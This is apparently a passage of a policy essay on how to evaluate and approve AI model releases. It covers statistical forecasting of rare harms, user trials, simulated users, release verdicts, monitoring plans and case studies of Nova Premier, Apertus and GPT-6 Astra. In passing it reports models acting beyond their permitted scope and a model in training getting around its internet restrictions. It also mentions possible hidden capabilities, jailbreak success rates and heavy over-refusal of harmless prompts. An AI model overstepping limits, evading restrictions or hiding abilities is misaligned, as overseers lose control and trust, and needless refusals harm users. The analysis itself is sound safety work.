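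They also showed that judging a model by one reply per question can be misleading. They put 313 harmful questions, without jailbreaks, to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but after 10,000 tries per question, it had given at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%. Two models can therefore tie on a single-reply test and still differ when millions of people ask the same questions.

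The method needs access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial chatbots. The team tested only single questions. It checked its estimates against 10,000 brute-force samples per question and left out questions for which those samples contained no harmful reply. Estimates far below 1 in 10,000 are therefore largely unchecked, even though they are the ones needed for a product with a billion users. One of them, 5 in a trillion, is too small to confirm by brute force.

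Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do without the weights. They start with $N$ random prompts, keep the fraction $p_0$ that produce the most extreme replies, generate variations on those, and repeat. If $n_F$ of the $N$ prompts in the final round produce the target behaviour after $m-1$ rounds of selection, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = p_0^{\,m-1}\,\frac{n_F}{N}$$

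For example, if each of three rounds keeps the worst tenth of prompts and 40 of the last 100 produce the behaviour, its probability is 4 in 10,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations and has been tried on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

But they measured overlong and repetitive replies, which waste computing power but do people little harm. Their prompts were also strings of word fragments generated by a random procedure, unlike anything the public would type. They warn that their probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. A committee could use these probabilities to compare models under identical conditions, but not to predict how many people would be harmed.

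### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

A test without failures can still show how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use that information to predict failures in a deployment much larger than the test. Most of the team worked at Anthropic.

They first estimate, for each test prompt, the probability $p$ that the model's reply shows the harmful behaviour. A prompt that succeeds once in 100,000 tries looks safe in an ordinary test, but it carries more information than a plain pass. They convert $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for the highest scores

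$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

The team fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Among $n$ prompts from the public, the worst should score near the level that only 1 in $n$ exceeds. Setting $S = 1/n$ gives the forecast:

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

In a made-up example, the line puts the worst of 100 prompts at 1 harmful reply in a million tries, and the worst of 1,000 at 1 in 10,000. If the line stays straight, the worst of 10,000 prompts will produce one about once in 460 tries, and the worst of a million about once in 15. The developer would then forecast that some user will find a prompt that produces harmful replies fairly often, even though its own tests may have produced none.

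To check the method, the team generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. In the main experiments, they measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, because that takes much less compute than sampling and judging whole replies.

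The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), so some of the other forecasts must have been off by a factor of thousands. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

These experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion conversations would extend the line by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think the method would still work, but they couldn't check it at that scale. They also assumed that the test and the deployment involve the same kinds of prompts, and that attackers don't adapt to the model.

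Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later tested forecasting on real users' prompts, using ones labelled "toxic" in the public WildChat collection. They tried to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was about 60 times too low.

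The forecast holds only if the line stays straight well beyond the data and the test includes the kinds of prompt that will turn out to be the most dangerous. If a rare kind appears among a billion conversations but not among a thousand test prompts, the line describes only the other kinds. A better formula may not help, since common prompts may reveal almost nothing about how the model handles rare ones.

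Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a model must never reveal a password, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. They used a gentler form of the training on the toxic prompts, and the typical improvement for one small model was only about threefold. The training is designed to discourage the model from becoming riskier just to match the forecast, but tuning a model to the tool that will judge it is odd. Evaluators would have to check the forecast on kinds of prompt that the developer hadn't used.

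Angell and colleagues got better results when they replaced the fixed sentence with their own estimates of harm. Using 30% of their reworded questions, they predicted the worst risk among the other 70% quite accurately. This task was easier, though, because they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same question could appear in both groups. The 70% that represented deployment was also little more than twice the size of the test.

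Given this record, a forecast above the agreed limit is a good reason to investigate, but a forecast below it is weak evidence that the model is safe.

### From the model's reply to the user's decision

An unsafe reply doesn't always cause harm, since the user may ignore it. Suppose a model gives 300,000 unsafe replies a week, a tenth of the users act on them, and a tenth of those are injured, for a total of 3,000 injuries. If each of the two shares could be three times higher or lower, the total could be anywhere from about 330 to 27,000. Testing the model more thoroughly makes the estimate of unsafe replies more precise, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty in either share.

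A good reply can also fail to help. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) measured how often this happens with medical advice, in a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the UK.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly gave them GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ to consult, or told them to use whatever they normally would at home. They collected 600 responses from each of the four groups.

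They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later ran the experiment again with a language model playing the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

A committee that relied on the models' own answers would have expected people to miss every relevant condition in about 5% of cases, but people missed them all in more than 65%.

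The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which works out to a success rate of at most about 48%. The two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do. The chatbots therefore brought no measurable benefit over what people already had at home, and may have done some harm.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with people, well below their score when they had the whole scenario. One reason is that users left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those.

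Users then left much of the correct advice out of their final answers. At best, about half of the conversations that mentioned a relevant condition led to a final answer that included one. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were right. Of the conditions users listed at the end, 39% were right, so users were hardly better than chance at picking the good suggestions.

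The models were also inconsistent. Two users described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain. A model told one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Medical exam questions didn't reveal these problems. Bean and colleagues picked 236 questions on the same conditions from a standard benchmark. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

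Nobody in the study was ill, so it measured people's decisions rather than actual injuries. Real patients might describe their symptoms more fully, because they can feel them and have more at stake, or they might do worse because they are frightened. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024. Newer models would probably score higher on their own, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether users would benefit. A model that asks better questions could close much of the gap, but more medical knowledge probably wouldn't help much, since the models already identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time.

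### When a trial finds no difference

For misuse, the corresponding question is whether a chatbot helps people do something dangerous that they couldn't do without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access to only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

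The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with the models did so (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%).

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the chatbot group's success rate to the internet-only group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 66 of every 1,000 novices succeed with the internet alone, between about 16 and 173 might succeed with a chatbot. The models could have prevented most of the successes or more than doubled them, so the trial isn't proof that chatbots don't help.

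The interval is so wide because the tasks were much harder than expected by the team, which had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. At the observed rates, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard approximation, it would have needed about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

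After the trial, the team combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that a novice with a chatbot was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is weaker evidence than one from a planned analysis, because the team chose the method after the low completion rates had become a problem.

Still, other results suggest a modest benefit. For instance, 68.8% of people with the models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without. People with the models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. A pass-or-fail outcome doesn't measure this kind of progress, which could matter for someone who had more than eight weeks.

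Even a very precise null result would apply only to these participants and models. A trained biologist might get more out of a chatbot, because she would notice its mistakes and ask better follow-up questions. Many participants underused the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis. GPT-5 became available only partway through the trial, and the models of late 2026 are considerably more capable. The team says its results may be unsuitable as a worst-case estimate.

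Some conditions also made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants had an equipped laboratory stocked with the materials and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. So a 5% success rate doesn't mean that 5% of would-be attackers could make a virus.

A standard shouldn't accept "no significant difference" as evidence of safety, because that rule would reward developers for running small trials, which are less likely to detect a difference. It makes more sense to compare the upper end of the interval with the largest increase the standard tolerates. If that limit were a 50% increase in novices' success, this trial would not have shown that the models met it, since the interval extends to an increase of 162%.

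### Simulated users and real ones

Recruiting hundreds of people for every release is slow and expensive, so developers often have another language model play the user. The Oxford study measured fairly directly how much accuracy this loses. Its simulated patients named a relevant condition at least 1.7 times as often as real people did. They also varied far too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did.

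Subtracting the average error from simulated-patient results would give the wrong answer for most individual illnesses, because the error is not constant. People were barely more likely to do badly in the scenarios where simulated patients did badly, and on the task of naming conditions, Bean and colleagues found no relationship.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 user simulators with 451 real participants on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely vague or frustrated, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also rated the agents more favourably than people did.

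*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on a set of retail tasks. The simulated users made the AI agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks, but worse on the hardest ones. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. This is a particular problem for a release standard because developers are most tempted to simulate the groups they know least about.

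Simulated users do better when the aim is only to rank products. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites an experiment in which simulators ranked AI assistants much as people did, although it covered only maths tutoring and document writing. A ranking may be enough to choose between two versions of a model, but applying a limit on harm requires estimating a rate, which simulated users have not done reliably.

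Replaying real conversations avoids the need to simulate a user, but only up to the model's next reply. Williams and colleagues simulated further turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. But they were forecasting how often the model misbehaves, and the Oxford results suggest that much of the trouble comes later, when the user decides what to do.

Simulated users are probably best used to search for failures cheaply. A standard could then require the developer to run a random sample of the same tasks with real people and publish both results, broken down by segment. The developer would need to repeat the comparison for each major release, because a new model may confuse real people in ways it doesn't confuse simulated users.

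### Trials that nobody should run

Some of the most informative experiments would be unethical. Researchers can't randomly assign suicidal people to a chatbot with an unknown failure rate, or ask novices to make a dangerous pathogen to see whether they succeed. Minors usually can't consent for themselves, which makes it harder to study one of the groups that most needs protection. Tests without human subjects can also be risky. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that methods that deliberately bring out many severe failures may be dangerous during the evaluation itself.

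The two trials above used substitutes for the real situations. Bean and colleagues gave healthy people written scenarios to limit the risk to participants, and recommend moving to more realistic conditions only once models succeed with scenarios. Hong and colleagues used tasks that stand in for the dangerous work, trained everyone in laboratory safety and got approval from an ethics board. A separate group of biosecurity, virology and national security experts also assessed the risks of publishing the results.

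For self-harm, clinicians can write realistic messages and judge the model's replies without exposing anyone at risk to them. This shows whether the model responds well, but not what a desperate person would do after reading the reply. To study emotional dependence, researchers should not try to make lonely people dependent on a chatbot, but they could ask volunteers who already use one heavily to stop for a few weeks and compare them with heavy users who continue. They would have to watch for volunteers who become distressed during the break.

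During a gradual release, a developer can also compare two versions of a safeguard by giving each to a random group of users, provided it has good reason to think both are acceptable. Serious harms are so rare that the groups must be huge. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one version halves a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, the developer would need nearly 4 million users in each group. A company with 1.2 billion users has enough, but it usually can't see the harm, which happens at home or in a hospital. It would have to ask users for access to their health records, and those who agree may not be the ones at greatest risk.

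## Making the release decision and reopening it

When testing ends, a release panel will usually have good results for some harms, bad results for others, and none for several that nobody could study safely. The panel needs a rule for turning this evidence, gaps included, into one verdict, and different rules can produce opposite verdicts from the same results.

### Averages and floors

Suppose a chatbot scores 98 out of 100 for refusing to help with weapons, 97 for resisting cyber misuse, 95 for honesty about its own actions, and 60 for its replies to people in crisis. Its average is 87.5, so it would pass a standard that requires an average of 80 but fail one that requires at least 80 on each criterion.

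The average is a poor rule here because the chatbot's good behaviour on weapons does nothing for people in crisis. Doubling the weight of the crisis score hardly helps, since the average is still 82. A developer could also raise the average by persuading the committee to add easy tests. With two more tests on which every model scores 100, the chatbot could score 0 with people in crisis and still average nearly 82.

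Floors prevent this, but they also reject more safe models. If a standard has 12 independent tests and each wrongly fails a safe model 5% of the time, the chance of a wrongful rejection is

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$$

The public then loses a useful product, and the developer has a fair complaint against the standard. If one overly strict judge scores all 12 tests, the mistakes will tend to happen together, and the true figure will be between 5% and 46%.

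The committee could bring wrongful rejections down to 5% overall by making each test more lenient, so that it wrongly fails a safe model only 0.43% of the time. But by a standard approximation, a test that used to catch a dangerous model 80% of the time would then catch it only 44% of the time. Getting back to 80% would take about twice as many trials.

Repeat testing takes fewer resources, because only models that fail need it. Suppose a model that fails a test can be retested once with fresh prompts. A safe model then fails any given test twice only 0.25% of the time, and the 12 tests together reject it about 3% of the time. But a dangerous model, which each run catches 80% of the time, now passes a test 36% of the time instead of 20%. If the developer can keep retrying, that model has a 67% chance of passing the test within five attempts and an 89% chance within ten.

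A standard should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance and make the developer report all of them. Adding up the failures from every run and applying the limit to the total would be safer still, because a lucky second run couldn't make up for a bad first one. Retraining the model between attempts is legitimate, since it may fix the problem. But if a developer trains ten versions, none of them any safer, and submits whichever passes, it has the same 89% chance of passing.

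### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument that uses the test results as evidence. The developer starts with a claim, such as "this chatbot seriously harms no more than 1 in 100,000 users in crisis each week", breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. Here, the smaller claims might be that the model writes a dangerous reply to 1 in 10,000 of these users each week and that a filter stops 90% of dangerous replies. If every dangerous reply that got past the filter caused serious harm, the chatbot would seriously harm 1 in 100,000 of these users each week.

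Reviewers then look for the weakest step, which here is probably the assumption that the filter works as well on this model's mistakes as it did in its own test. If the model and the filter both miss indirect hints about suicide, the filter may stop only half of the dangerous replies. The true rate would then be 1 in 20,000, five times the limit. The separate scores for the model and the filter wouldn't show this, so the reviewers would ask the developer to run the filter on dangerous replies that the model had written.

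In a safety case, the developer must explain why its results indicate safety, an explanation critics have found missing from companies' evaluation reports. A safety case can also cover harms that have no score. But the developer chooses the structure and the evidence, and it already knows what conclusion it wants. Two panels could also judge the same argument differently, so the verdict is less repeatable than one reached by comparing a score with a limit.

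OpenAI's safety cases must provide stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's November policy document. OpenAI accepts that this will slow its releases.

The two methods work best together. A standard could set floors for severe harms and require a safety case that connects the test results to harm to the public. A model that fails any floor should not be released, however persuasive its safety case, and a weak safety case should be able to block the release of a model that meets every floor.

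### Five possible verdicts

A panel needs more options than yes and no, because the evidence may support some uses of a model and not others.

| Verdict | Evidence it needs | If that evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| General release | The full product meets every floor, and the safety case covers the whole public | Choose a narrower verdict |
| Release with named limits | The product meets every floor within the limits, and users can't easily get around them | Keep the restricted feature off |
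| Staged release | Tests rule out intolerable severe harm, and the developer can detect harm at each stage | Stay at the current stage |
| More testing | A test could answer a specific question by a fixed date | Don't release yet |
| No release | The model fails a floor, or nobody can rule out an intolerable severe harm | Return to more testing |

This table mostly puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has the model, the usage logs and the revenue. Developers can object that nobody can prove a model harmless, so a demanding panel could delay every release forever. A panel can answer this by asking for less proof when a mistake is easy to correct. For a catastrophic harm, the developer would have to show that even the upper end of the estimate is below the limit. For bad advice about household repairs, the best estimate and a staged release might be enough.

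OpenAI reached two of these verdicts on GPT-6 Astra in four weeks. On 7 August 2026, the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, and it then expanded its safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September it had gathered more evidence, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concludes that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

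OpenAI released Astra two days later with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened. The company had planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A panel reviewing such a release would need to know how often an ordinary user can get the model to perform tasks reserved for the testers.

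A staged release limits how many people a mistake can affect. If $n$ people use a product for a week and none of them suffers serious harm, the upper bound on the weekly harm rate is about $3/n$. If $m$ people use it the following week, the expected number of victims is at most about $3m/n$. However many users a developer already has, multiplying them by ten at each stage risks about 30 victims per stage, while doubling them risks about six. Going from 10,000 users to 1.2 billion would take 17 weeks of doubling or six weeks of multiplying by ten.

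These numbers depend on the developer hearing about every serious harm within a week. If it hears about only one in ten, the faster pace risks about 300 victims per stage and the slower one about 60. The numbers also depend on later users resembling earlier ones, which they often don't. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use on 17 November and began offering a version for everyday conversation in ChatGPT six days later, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

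### Amazon's Nova Premier

In 2025, Amazon declared its Nova Premier model safe for public release after testing it for risks involving weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* that "external reviewers concur" with this verdict, but the reviewers' findings reported in the paper are narrower than the verdict.

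Nemesys Insights, which reviewed the weapons evidence, gave the model 120 prompts about biology, and three experts scored each answer. The model directly answered 78 prompts, including 44 (61%) of the prompts that experts had marked "Definitely Should Not Respond". The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross Amazon's threshold for biological weapons, though the report calls the analysis limited and exploratory.

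METR reviewed the evidence on automated research and rescored the model's work on six engineering tasks. It found that each solution either didn't work or was materially worse than the reference solution, and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. But Amazon had left its content filters on during some simulated research scenarios, so METR recommended repeating certain tests with the filters off to check that the model wasn't hiding its abilities.

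Krishna and colleagues report no human review of the cyber evidence other than by Amazon's own security teams. In one hacking challenge, the filters blocked the model before it could finish an exploit, so we can learn little from the result about what the model could do without them.

The outside reviewers supported the claim that Nova Premier was below two thresholds, and one of them asked for more tests. Their findings don't cover the ordinary harms a public product can do. In 100 rounds of simulations with several agents, judge models flagged behaviour in 56% of Nova Premier's scenarios, compared with 33% for its predecessor. Amazon concluded that none of this behaviour crossed its thresholds, but a rule against releasing a model that does worse than its predecessor would have stopped the release.

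The burden of proof mattered too. Amazon accepted a limited study that found the capability insufficient. Under the approach OpenAI later took with Astra, it would have had to ask whether such a small study could rule out the dangerous capability, and I doubt it could.

### Apertus 1.5

Apertus 1.5 is a pair of open-weight models from a project led by Swiss public research institutions. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) state in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* that a single risk can block a release if it is both likely and severe. Testers manually evaluate every candidate model, and the safety lead then recommends for or against release.

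The team removed the refusals from its own models and tested the modified versions. It also gave early access to outside organisations, including Spiez Lab, a Swiss government laboratory, for weapons and Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland for hacking. The modified models wrote realistic-looking weapons recipes, but none the team examined was complete enough to follow at home or added anything to what is on the web. Orange found the models much less useful for attacks than other common open-weight models.

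The team tested the candidate models in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, and found that they consistently warned users about harmful health advice in every language except Serbian. The team decided not to block the release, reasoning that the models were still an improvement on other commonly used open-weight models. This is a marginal-risk argument with competitors as the baseline. Requiring the models to meet a minimum standard in each language might well have led to a different decision.

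The team only partially tested for suicide and self-harm. It ran manual tests but didn't report the results because it couldn't guarantee that the tests measured the right thing. It also ran out of time to add a benchmark for "human-AI configuration", a category that includes emotional dependence. The team keeps the criteria for the manual review secret because they could help attackers, but it offers its report on request.

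The team deserves credit for publishing these gaps, since a panel can see where to ask for more testing. The report also shows that safety training raised the smaller model's refusal rate from 3.6% to 81.5% on a set of difficult but supposedly harmless prompts. The model should refuse some of those prompts, but a panel should still ask how much useful help the public has lost.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

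OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to the Wall Street Journal, reprinted in Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor on honesty and authorisation, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

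The model had also become better at writing and at finishing long tasks without help. OpenAI didn't let these gains offset the losses, so it seems to have applied something like a minimum standard, or a rule against getting worse. Saachi Jain told Reuters that the company has "an extremely high bar" for what it ships to users, according to The Standard's *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*. These accounts include no test scores or findings from outside reviewers.

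Requiring a new model only to be no worse than its predecessor would set a low bar. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which in UK AISI's simulations sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and took it anyway, as Eastern Eye reports.

According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI planned to find out what had caused the regression and keep refining the underlying model after withholding GPT-6.1. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) covers the new model's professional skills and efficiency but gives no results for honesty or staying within scope. Readers of that coverage can't tell whether OpenAI fixed the problem or a later version happened to pass. A standard could settle this by requiring results for both versions on the same fresh tests.

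### Why a verdict expires

A verdict applies to the product and the public that the panel considered, and both change. New tools can make the same model more dangerous, whether it is used inside a company or as a public chatbot. For example, when OpenAI's employees start using a model internally, they can give it access to the wider internet, Slack and the company's code, and IT之家 reports that the company acknowledges the extra risk.

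New attacks can quickly invalidate a release decision. In one benchmark, the smaller Apertus model complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests but 31.5% of those that used human-written jailbreaks. If a panel had approved a product based on direct requests alone, its estimate of harmful compliance would be far too low once those jailbreaks spread.

Model updates are harder to handle because developers make so many of them. Repeating every test after each small change would delay all updates, including safety fixes. A standard could require a short set of tests for any change and a full review for a new model, a new tool or a move to a different group of users.

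Some changes will escape notice, so the verdict also needs an expiry date. Suppose that each month there is a 5% chance that an unnoticed change makes the verdict wrong. The chance that it has become wrong is then about 26% after six months and 46% after a year. On those numbers, a six-month limit seems sensible for a widely used product, but the 5% is a guess, and a panel should revise it as it learns how often old verdicts turn out to be wrong.

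### A monitoring plan

Between reviews, the developer needs to measure specific quantities and agree beforehand what it will do if they change. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Quantity | Expected | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous replies per million conversations about self-harm | 50 | 75 | Tighten the filter within a day and repeat the test |
| Unauthorised actions per million agent tasks | 20 | 40, or one with serious damage | Turn off the tool involved |
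| Share of conversations from people in crisis | 2% | 3% | Recalculate the overall harm rate |
| Success rate of newly published jailbreaks | 1% | 5% | Suspend the affected feature until a fix works |
| Refusals of harmless health questions | 3% | 6% | Adjust the filter and test it again |
| Deaths or serious injuries linked to the product | 0 | 1 credible report | Reopen the verdict within three days |

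A trigger is only useful if the sample is large enough. Suppose the developer checks 100,000 conversations about self-harm a week, expects five dangerous replies, and acts if it finds ten or more. Even if the true rate never changed, there would be about an 81% chance of at least one false alarm a year. If the rate doubled, the developer would have only a 54% chance of noticing in any given week. With a million conversations a week and a trigger of 75, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 3% a year, and the developer would almost certainly catch a doubling in the first week. But people would have to read ten times as many harmless replies that the judge model had flagged by mistake.

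The developer also has to act quickly. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got around its internet restrictions. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours more to stop the run, according to Mint. OpenAI has since built Control Room, a system that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家. This shortens only the time between the order and the stop, so a monitoring plan should also name who can give the order, including at night, and let that person act before anyone has proved what went wrong.

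The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to a report on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

A company can't do any of this to copies of an open-weight model. OpenAI postponed an open-weight release in July 2025 to do more safety testing, according to OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The developer can still take down its own download page, publish a corrected version and warn people. The Apertus team requires users to accept a use policy before downloading its models, which also gives it a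 way to send them updates, but it can't reach everyone who gets a copy from somebody else.

Open-weight developers therefore have to do most of their staging before the release. A month before publishing Apertus 1.5, the team gave the weights to 15 organisations, where about 50 engineers and experts checked whether the models were ready to deploy. One company, OnPrem.ai, found that a faulty setting let the larger model keep generating text after calling a tool and invent the tool's answer. The team corrected the setting before the release. If it had found the fault afterwards, some people would probably still be running the old copy.

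### The comparison with drug approval

Drug companies usually test a new medicine on a few dozen people, then on hundreds, and often on thousands, before they ask a regulator to approve it for a stated use. Monitoring continues after approval, because a side effect that never appeared among 3,000 patients could still affect 1 in 1,000. The company bears the burden of proof, so a lack of evidence normally counts against approval. A release standard for AI could adopt the same rule, at least for severe harms.

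The methods of phased drug trials apply only partly to model releases. Participants in a drug trial consent to the risk, doctors examine them, and most large trials have a comparison group. Early users of a chatbot may not know they are part of a test, and nobody checks their health. A developer could get closer to a real trial by recruiting volunteers for the first stages and randomly giving some of them the previous model.

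The practice of approving medicines for a stated use carries over to a model for vetted security staff, but much less well to a free app. Doctors and pharmacists oversee the use of many medicines, whereas most people use a chatbot alone. This also makes harms harder to detect after release. A doctor who sees an unusual rash can ask what medicines the patient takes, but may not think to ask about chatbots.

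Accelerated approval is a useful precedent. For some serious diseases, the US drug regulator accepts an indirect measure, such as a shrinking tumour, and usually requires the company to confirm afterwards that patients benefit. If the later trial fails, the regulator can withdraw the approval. An AI model's test scores are also indirect measures, so a provisional release with a deadline for real-world evidence seems a good fit.

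A medicine is a fixed product, and a company that makes an important change to the formula has to go back to the regulator. A chatbot's developer, by contrast, may change the product every week, so a panel has to approve the process for making changes as well as the version it tested.

Drug trials also have a defined patient group. Researchers can exclude pregnant women, for example, and the company can put a warning on the label. A chatbot's developer can publish a warning too, but it often doesn't know whether the person reading it is an adult.

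## Who writes the standard and checks that it is followed

In the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based, no agency routinely decides whether a model may be released. A drug regulator, by contrast, can block the sale of a medicine by refusing to approve it.

In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls days after their launch, according to TechCentral, a South African news site. Researchers at Amazon had got around one of Fable 5's safeguards and found that the model would identify security flaws in code. Anthropic replied that less capable rival models could do the same, but it had to disable both models worldwide overnight. It restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules, protocol or playbook. A published standard could have given both sides a way to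 settle the dispute, but someone would have had to write it, and the company and the government each had an interest in the outcome.

### Four possible authors

This table is a rough comparison of four kinds of organisation that could write or enforce a release standard.

| | Expertise | Speed | Independence | Legal force | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal standards body | Broad, but few specialists in advanced models | Years | Companies take part, but no single interest should dominate | None until a law or contract refers to the standard | Worldwide |
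| Government institute | Strong, but with few staff | Months | Independent of companies, not of ministers | Usually none | One country and its partners |
| Industry-funded body | Easiest access to specialists and computing power | Months | Weak unless outsiders control it | None without a law behind it | Its members |
| Regulator that can block release | Depends on whom it can hire | Slow to set up, then fast | Exposed to politics and lobbying | Strong | Its own market |

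ISO and IEC's AI committee is drafting ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red-teaming language models, and has a preliminary project on the safety of AI models and systems, according to FS Club's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). European standards bodies are drafting a standard on AI risk management. Gealy, who works at SaferAI, edits both ISO/IEC projects and co-edits the European one, so the pool of people doing this work may be very small. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, an Oxford comparison of formal standards with companies' own safety frameworks, found that formal standards are often abstract, were not designed for the most advanced models and change too slowly to keep up with them.

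Government institutes can move faster than ISO. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute set out a plan to develop best practice that could later inform formal standards. This makes sense because the institute can try a method on real models for a year before ISO's members spend several years agreeing on its wording. But an institute depends on the government that funds it. The director of the UK institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), resigned after three months, as Mullick (2026) reports in *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief*. Institutes like these also mostly test by agreement, so a developer that disliked the results might stop sharing its models.

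The other two arrangements were at the centre of the American debate in 2026.

### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He called for a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokerage firms. These firms pay for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it.

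According to TechCentral, AI companies would fund the body, and independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. It would test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities in cyberattack, biology and deception. Companies would at first volunteer their models "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market, whether its weights were open or closed and wherever its developer was based.

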